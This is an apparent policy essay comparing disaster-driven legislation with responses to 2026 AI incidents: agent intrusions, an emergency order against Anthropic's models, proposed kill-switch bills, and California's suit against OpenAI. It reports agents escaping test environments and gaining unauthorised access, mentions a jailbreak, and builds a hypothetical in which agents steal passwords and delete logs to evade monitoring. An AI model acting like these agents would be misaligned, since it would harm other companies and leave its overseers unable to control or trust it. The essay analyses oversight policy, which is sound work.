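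Frontier AI resembles earthquakes in some ways. Incidents come without warning, many of the leading companies are in California, and a small profession of outside evaluators has begun to testify to legislators. Containing and monitoring a model is an engineering task, but limits on building more capable models are more like limits on building near the coast, because they take away something influential people want.

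Birkland's *After Disaster* describes a similar difference between industrial accidents. According to the publisher's summary, anger over the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were intangible, had less concrete results. The AI intrusions of 2026 are closer to Three Mile Island in this respect, because most people never saw any damage.

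Attention to one danger can also draw attention away from another. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his finding that the government's shift in focus after the September 11 attacks helped erode its capacity to manage disasters, as became obvious when Hurricane Katrina struck.

### Thalidomide, nuclear accidents and the ozone hole

Doctors in 46 countries prescribed the sedative thalidomide to women who were pregnant or later became pregnant, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill before the Senate when the story reached the front pages in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a version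 of the bill on October 10, less than three months later.

The law was demanding and still shapes the industry, but it mostly addressed a different problem from the one the scandal raised. Its best-known provision requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market with powers she already had. Kefauver had been concerned mainly with high prices, but most of his provisions on those were dropped. The scandal helped to pass a bill that was already available.

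At Three Mile Island, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. President Carter appointed a commission, and its report led to major changes in how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls for human operators. The industry also founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979.

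This is compatible with Birkland's finding of weak results in Congress. A regulator with broad powers already existed, so it could impose new requirements on plants without a major new statute. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI. After a comparable accident, federal officials would have to use a power Congress had granted for another purpose or ask for a new one.

Chernobyl is the usual example of a shock that led quickly to international law. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Within five months governments had agreed on two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other after one. They negotiated through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had nuclear engineers and treaty drafters.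 The Soviet Union was already a member, so it could take part without having to attend a conference convened by its rivals.

After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on two treaties in 1986, perhaps partly because the treaties required little. A government must report an accident and may ask for help, but neither treaty requires it to run its reactors more safely. Fukushima received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale for nuclear accidents, yet members of the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that the 1986 treaties had already filled the most obvious gap. Binding international inspections of reactors would have been a much larger concession.

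The ozone treaty went much further but took longer. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. The chemical industry held off regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Under the treaty, countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

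By then the UN Environment Programme had prepared a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed profitable substitutes, expected to make money from a treaty, and dropped its opposition. That made it easier for the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, to back a strong treaty. Frontier AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell in place of more capable models, although those that already pay for careful testing may gain from a rule that makes their competitors do the same.

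Writers on AI governance have compared these cases with COVID-19 and drawn out five conditions under which a warning shot seems more likely to lead to an international agreement:

- Institutional capacity: a trusted body with technical expertise can convene governments and draft a text.
- Clear attribution: nobody can seriously dispute the cause.
- Transnational harm: the damage crosses borders.
- Political alignment: governments' interests do not pull them apart.
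- Available solutions: a technical or legal remedy is ready to use.

COVID-19 met some of the conditions for binding rules, since it harmed every country and the World Health Organization already existed. But governments argued over its origin, and the pandemic agreement of 2025 took over three years to negotiate, has no enforcement powers and does not include the United States. It was unusually clear who was behind the AI intrusions of 2026, but no international body has the standing on AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had on nuclear reactors.

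These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The cases are famous ones that people in AI governance already cite, and there are too few to show which of the five overlapping conditions matter most. Political alignment is hard to judge without knowing whether the governments later agreed. The outcome is also narrow, since a treaty needs many governments and the thalidomide law needed only one. A fairer test would be to list every serious accident in several industries over a fixed period, including the forgotten ones, and score the conditions before looking up what followed.

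### Congress after the intrusions

Members of Congress had plenty of proposals in 2026. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. The speed suggests that they already had most of the text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that drew attention to it. The bill matches that event even less closely than the 1962 drug law matched the one before it, although legislators can still amend the bill.

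By mid-September, when the Anthropic resignation was in the news, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus on any of them and that the president remained opposed to regulation.

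Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a narrow bill on shutdown controls because he thought nothing larger could pass. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he considered an AI bill "impossible" before the midterm elections and unlikely in the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress. Two weeks later, bipartisan talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was frustrated but had no agreement to bring to the committee.

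President Trump cited competition with China as a reason to speed up AI development and called the proposals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The argument about China has some force against a halt that binds only American companies, but much less against incident reporting, which would barely slow anyone down. A shock does not necessarily weaken the argument, because the more capable AI agents appear to be at hacking, the worse it seems to fall behind a rival that has them.

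Concern about China had the opposite effect on chip policy, where it increased support for restrictions. On October 29 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe how members of both parties also tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

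The department may have been working on its rule before the story broke, so the 18-day gap does not prove that the story caused the rule. Still, this shock had advantages that the July disclosure lacked: an agency already had the necessary powers, several bills on chips were well advanced, and fear of China was a reason to regulate.

The November elections removed one obstacle to a law on frontier models. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control of both chambers in January 2027. Even if united, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means winning over about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House.

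Democrats also disagree among themselves about who should write the law. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced models, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes. A major disagreement is whether states may keep their own stricter rules.

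By December 4, the July disclosure had led to hearings, bills and a caucus, but no federal statute. That day, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. Lieu, whom House Democrats have chosen as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for mandatory audits, was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because states were passing their own laws.

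### California's change of course

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and shutdown controls. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he feared the bill would hold back innovation. He signed the milder SB 53 in 2025, and in 2026 he asked for much of what he had rejected in SB 1047.

On September 18, 2026, after the intrusions and the Anthropic resignation, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules within two months. He released their recommendations on November 18. They include mandatory independent testing, state safety standards and a power for officials to order a shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15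 days to 48 hours and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The limits on AI design go beyond SB 1047, but the recommendations leave out the clearer liability that bill would have introduced.

The incidents probably had a good deal to do with California's decision to strengthen its AI rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. But politicians use press releases to give the reasons they want people to hear, and other things had changed since 2024. More of the industry accepted outside evaluation, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to use it. Newsom was also widely expected to run for president, and strict rules in California set him apart from Trump.

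Comparing the two years is still informative because the same governor was considering similar proposals. In 2024 the legislature had already passed SB 1047, so Newsom's veto was the last obstacle, and his change of mind mattered a great deal. No one person in Washington, except perhaps Trump, could have cleared the way for a federal law so easily. This difference fits Baumgartner and Jones's idea of friction, although California's Democratic majorities and long involvement with AI policy would also help explain it.

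Newsom's recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. He has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Purser's institute wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, which would avoid a delay while the subject was fresh.

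### The case against waiting for a warning shot

Some people who want strict rules on AI hope that a limited disaster will build support for such rules. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, considers this hope callous and mistaken. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals report the deaths separately. One blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation. The next such event shocks people less because they have heard of something like it before.

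Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean. They have to recognise it quickly as evidence that AI is dangerous and see from it what they should do next. Advocates therefore have to explain the danger and propose a response in advance, which is the same work they would do if they expected no warning.

A more basic objection, which a reader quotes from the essayist Gwern in the comments on Elmore's essay, is that people have to interpret an event as a warning shot, and they can draw the opposite conclusion. If an AI system tries to deceive someone and fails, one person sees a narrow escape while another sees a minor bug that did no harm. People in hazardous industries often get used to small failures in this way until a large one occurs.

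The events of summer 2026 support part of this. People disagreed about blame, and outsiders had to trace some of the incidents. But attribution may be easier than Elmore's hospital example suggests, since OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach about a week after the victim announced it. A company that expected to face criminal charges for thousands of deaths might be much less willing to admit responsibility.

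The main reply is that some measures are politically impossible until something goes wrong, however well advocates have prepared. Stefan Torges, responding to Elmore, pointed out that political scientists have reasonable evidence for theories in which shocks make large changes possible. He also thought that using such an opportunity takes a lot of groundwork, so he and Elmore disagree less than it first appears. SB 1047 supports Torges's view. In 2024 it had a sponsor, a full text and a majority in the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Two years later, the same governor wanted several of its main provisions.

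It is also a good example for Elmore's side, because without the failed bill Newsom's advisers would have had less to work from in the two months he gave them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said in September that his 2024 framework was still guiding policy.

The harder choice for advocates is whether to accept a weak law before a shock or hold out for a strong one after it. A weak law might satisfy legislators and reduce the pressure for anything more. In California, however, a weak law seems to have made the next step easier, since the 2026 recommendations build on the safety frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 already requires. One state is not much evidence, but holding out is also risky because nobody can choose how severe the shock will be.

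## Emergency orders that restrict a model within days

An emergency order is a government command to restrict or stop a system at once, before any trial or rulemaking. Legislatures usually take months or years to respond to a shock, and lawsuits can take as long. The US government issued an emergency order against Anthropic in June 2026, using a law that Congress had written for other purposes. Members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have since proposed replacements.

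Four elements define an emergency power to restrict a model. The trigger is what must happen, or what an official must believe, before an order is lawful. The decision-maker is whoever issues the order. The permitted measures can range from blocking one account to halting the training of a new model. The review rules determine who can overturn the order, how quickly, and whether the model stays off in the meantime. These elements have to be judged together. For example, a loose trigger is less worrying if a judge will review the order within a week. If officials learn of the danger two weeks late, even a strict trigger is of little use.

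### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June. Both use the same underlying model, which is in the same class as the Mythos Preview that the company had withheld from the public in April. According to the Indian Express, Fable 5 was for general use and passed sensitive questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to a small group of security experts and infrastructure providers.

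Within days, an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

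The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

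Other accounts of the reasons conflict. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. A separate, single-source report suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said that nobody in government had raised this.

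These two reasons would justify different orders. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so a ban on foreign nationals is a poor response to one. The ban makes more sense as a response to Chinese access, though it also covered citizens of allied countries and some Anthropic employees. Officials may have chosen the restriction available to them under export law.

Anthropic also objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in saying so, since it was losing business while preparing to sell shares to the public. But its objection to the process could be valid even if it was wrong about the jailbreak. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and without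 a published standard, the Commerce Department could not easily show that it would have treated a competitor the same way.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that trusted organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The public had been without Fable for nearly three weeks.

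### Whether answering a query is an export

Export controls have covered software and technical data for decades, and disputes over encryption in the 1990s settled that the government can control code as well as goods. But the rules are designed for cases in which somebody sends an identifiable item to somebody else. When a user in Paris asks Fable a question, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) stay on a server in the United States, and only the answer crosses the border.

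The government's best argument relies on the "deemed export" doctrine, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if neither the person nor the technology leaves the country. If using a frontier model is like receiving controlled technical knowledge, Anthropic is exporting each time it serves a foreign user. Lutnick's letter of June 26 expressly mentioned deemed exports (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

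The opposing argument is that the user receives an answer, not the technology. An engineer who studies a controlled blueprint can build what it shows, but a customer who asks Fable to fix a bug learns almost nothing about how to build Fable. This argument is weaker if a rival collects enough answers to train a copy, or if a single answer contains technical data that the rules already control.

Anthropic complied with the order, and the department withdrew it after 18 days, which left the legal question open. A company would also struggle to get a court to decide that question, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under the Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

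Reddie notes the irony that the government can use export controls against a model its developer can switch off, but not against one that can't be recalled. Models whose weights anyone can download have so far not been subject to these controls, because nobody can contain them after publication.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A developer with such checks could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The checks would also make the next order less disruptive, so officials might issue it more readily.

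### Four proposed replacements

All four proposals would replace the improvised use of export law with a power designed for AI, but they differ on nearly every element.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they can restrict | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing: 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or loss of control, concealment or resistance to shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | Use of the model, from single accounts to full shutdown | After the order takes effect |
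| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment and internal use | Agency hearing first, then a court |
| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | State officials | The least restrictive measure that works | After the order takes effect |
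| Anthropic's draft | Similar scale to the FRONTIER Act | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or deployment | Before the order takes effect |

The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million apply to only one of the four triggers in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). An order would also be lawful if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, even if no harm resulted. Read literally, the concealment trigger could cover an agent that left a failed step out of its log, so the bill's requirement that the response be proportionate is important for preventing excessive orders in minor cases.

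The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had complied, which officials would check. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the secretary didn't respond for five days, the request would count as refused. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

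As Anadolu Agency explains, Homeland Security would have no shutoff switch of its own and no direct access to developers' servers, so it would depend on the company to carry out the order. The bill's printed text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. That timing may explain why the emergency powers don't include structured testing.

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, is the only one of the two House bills that expressly lets officials halt a model's development. The commerce secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary determination that a catastrophic risk is present or impending. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was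 too close to wait. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis, and would lapse after 90 days unless a new finding supported renewal.

A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would bear the burden of proof, but the secretary could choose the hearing officer. Until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. The process could keep a major product off the market for a long time based on one official's preliminary view, though the company would at least see the evidence.

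The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of June's order on that ground would be unenforceable. But this limit depends on the government's reason for acting. If officials said they were protecting American technology from China and did not mention a catastrophe, a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

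**California's recommendations.** Under the plan Newsom released in November, developers would have to contain their own dangerous models, and the state would step in if they could not or would not. An order would take effect immediately, and the company could ask a court for a temporary injunction against it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that companies would have 24 hours instead of 48 to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

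According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the measures would require developers to prepare ways to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, in cooperation with the cloud companies that host their models. Independent bodies would periodically test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The state's report concedes that it would be difficult to disable a model already running on independent servers.

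In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. Even if the Commerce Department was sure of the danger, it could not suspend a model without persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act instead.

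Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim (2026) was much more critical, arguing in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Within days Anthropic promised to revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

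Hashim's comparison with current law is fair, because in June the Commerce Department needed only a letter. But the FRONTIER Act would also stop officials from using export controls this way. The important difference between the two is whether a model keeps running while the government proves its case. Anthropic understandably prefers a judge, having just been through an order it considered mistaken. A judge would also have been a useful check in June, when the company and the government disagreed about what the evidence was.

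### One incident under all four

Suppose a popular model runs agents that manage cloud accounts for businesses. On a Monday, an engineer at one business discovers that the agents have stolen passwords from other companies and deleted the logs that would have revealed the theft. They have caused about $20 million in damage and hurt nobody. Two of the passwords give access to the control systems of a regional water utility. The developer suspends the agents involved but refuses to take the model offline, because it believes it has fixed the fault.

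Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could issue an order that day. The damage is far below $100 million, but an order would still be allowed because the agents hid their actions from monitoring. The secretary would have to establish only that they had done so, not that anything worse would follow. The weak point is that the government might not find out quickly. Homeland Security would know on Monday if the engineer called, but the developer would have 15 days to file a report.

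Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could also act on Monday, but would first have to make a preliminary determination that more than 50 people were in imminent danger. The stolen utility passwords might support that finding. Without the passwords, the case would probably fail, however alarming the agents' behaviour was. A licensed outside evaluator that concluded the danger was imminent would have had to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary's order could cover the company's internal use of the model and new models that the company trained largely on this one.

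In California, the developer would have to report by Tuesday if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, and otherwise probably by Wednesday. The state would step in because the developer refused to go further. Officials would need compelling evidence and would have to choose the least restrictive measure, so they might disable the agents and leave the ordinary chatbot running. The developer could be in court the same week, but the agents would stay off unless a judge intervened.

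Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need evidence that could convince a judge of an imminent danger about as large as the FRONTIER Act requires. Federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day in urgent cases. But officials would still have to find out what had happened, write it up and answer the developer's claim that it had fixed the fault. An order by the middle of the week therefore seems optimistic, and the model would keep running until a judge issued one.

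If the agents instead belong to an unreleased model in an internal test, Homeland Security would probably have no power to act, as with the Hugging Face intrusion. The FRONTIER Act would still apply because it covers internal use.

### Deciding the triggers in advance

In June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, was already evaluating frontier models under agreements with the main developers. Hoefer argues that the government still lacked a published standard for which findings should lead to which restrictions.

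Such a standard would have to be based on one of two theories. Under an incremental-risk theory, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do materially more than other available tools do. Under a capability theory, they can restrict any model that has the dangerous ability, whether or not other models have it. Anthropic's defence in June was an incremental-risk argument. It has some force, because banning one of several equivalent models does a lot of harm to its users and barely slows an attacker. But if every developer can make the same argument, officials can't restrict any of those models. The capability theory is also easier to apply, because officials need to test only one model rather than survey the whole market. Hoefer expects agencies to gradually adopt it for that reason.

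The FRONTIER Act takes a somewhat unclear position on this. For weapons, it counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", which seems to mean incremental risk. It then excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore argue that the same information is in a textbook, but might not be able to argue that GPT-5.5 also provides it. Anthropic's main argument in June might well have failed under this definition.

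In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers help define the triggers. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One of its claims might be that the model cannot help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a realistic setting. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency containment. The proposal draws on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

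This would have made the June dispute more manageable. If Anthropic had claimed in advance that narrow jailbreaks of Fable gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, both sides could have tested the Amazon finding against that claim. But the developer writes the case and would have little to report if it claimed little, so an agency would need the power to reject a weak case. Ortega's trigger is also very sensitive, which suits a reporting duty much better than a shutdown.

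*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines how triggers fail in practice. It develops eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten real and constructed cases. Five cases led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious AI cause, but much less well for harms that build up from many small ones.

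Gomez and colleagues find that existing laws often apply only after harm that the developer cannot see. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may notice the theft within hours, but the damage would happen on somebody else's computers, perhaps months later. Gomez and colleagues recommend acting before harm when severe and irreversible damage is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. The equivalents they propose for AI are help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights and loss of the developer's control.

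They also found gaps below the large thresholds. A breach that affects 10,000 people may be serious without approaching 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophe by a single incident, but a series of smaller intrusions alarmed people in the summer of 2026. European financial regulation requires firms to add up computer failures that share a cause, and an AI law could do the same.

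The researchers tested their own framework on only ten cases, which they also chose themselves. Many officials would want to hear about an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but the researchers' criteria discarded it. The point about hidden harm does not depend on the sample, though, because it follows from how model theft works.

A list of triggers written in 2026 will miss some dangers of 2028, and a developer that knows the exact threshold can stay just below it or avoid running the test that would show it had crossed. A law could address the first problem by letting officials act on an unlisted danger if they met a higher standard of proof. The second is harder to solve without outside evaluators who choose their own tests.

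### False alarms and delay

Officials who act on thin evidence may disrupt a useful product needlessly, but if they wait, it may be too late to do anything. The International AI Safety Report describes much the same dilemma in a passage that a California State Assembly analysis quotes.

As a rough rule, an emergency order is worth issuing if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm it would do, *r* is the share of that harm the order would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the order. To use invented figures, suppose that the harm would be $10 billion, the order would prevent half of it, and each day without the model would cost its users and developer $30 million. An 18-day order, like the one in June, would then cost $540 million and be worth issuing only if the danger were at least about 11% likely. A three-day order would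 cost $90 million and be worth issuing at just under 2%, provided that officials could extend it if the evidence held up.

The harm from a false alarm therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to correct. This is a reason to let officials act quickly on modest evidence but require much better evidence within days. The FRONTIER Act has the right structure for that, but its first stage could last 45 days. Having a judge review the order within a week would remove much of the difference between that act and Anthropic's draft. The problem with the Kill Switch Act is that its order continues until someone lifts it.

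Some of the harm from a false alarm would outlast the order. Security staff who use the model to find and fix flaws would lose access along with everyone else. Hospitals or utilities that rely on it could have serious problems within hours, which is why the Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider backup systems and earlier versions. Companies may also become less willing to share what they find. Amazon's report led to a product being off the market for nearly three weeks, and a developer that expects the same treatment has a reason not to disclose jailbreaks in its own models.

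The harm from delay, by contrast, can increase suddenly. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, an order can stop it on any day, so waiting until tomorrow may change little. Once someone has stolen the weights, or an agent has copied them to computers outside the developer's control, the order can stop only the original. Evidence that this is about to happen should justify a faster response than evidence of a flaw the developer can still patch, even if the two dangers look equally large. In June, the reported jailbreak was a patchable flaw. Chinese copying of Mythos would have been much harder to reverse, so the case for acting that Friday depends mostly on that reason, which has the least public evidence behind it.

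## Lawsuits, court orders and outside monitors

An emergency order can take a model off the market within a day, but it does little to change how the developer tests its next one. A court order can change a company's daily practice and last for decades. It needs no new statute, because laws against deceiving customers or endangering the public already apply to AI companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made this point a year before the intrusions of summer 2026. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that, after a teenager who had used ChatGPT killed himself, Bonta listed antitrust, consumer protection and criminal law among the tools he already had. He let OpenAI decide how to make its product safer at the time, but in November 2026 he asked a judge to make the decision.

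### From subpoena to court order

A case usually begins with an investigation. Before suing anyone, a state attorney general can issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony. If the evidence looks strong enough, the attorney general files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the court orders the state wants. In the next stage, called discovery, each side has to give the other relevant evidence.

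A judge can restrain the company before the trial with a preliminary injunction. California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime. But if public officials seek an injunction that a statute provides for and show that they will probably win, the judge presumes that the risk to the public outweighs the company's losses.

Many cases end in a settlement. If the judge enters the settlement as an order, it becomes a consent decree, which the court can enforce. The company's alternative to consenting is a trial, and once it consents it cannot withdraw. A decree may also require a monitor, an outside person or firm that reports on whether the company is complying.

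If the company breaks the order, the state can return to the same judge without starting a new case. The judge can hold the company in contempt, fine it or tighten the terms. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, each intentional violation of an injunction can also cost the company up to $6,000.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026. He served a subpoena around the start of October. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters.

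The complaint contains two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which is largely a consumer protection law despite its name. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, so breaking a hacking ban can support a civil case. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to mislead the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

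The second claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares. Blocked roads and foul air are the traditional examples. The interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

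Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta also alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

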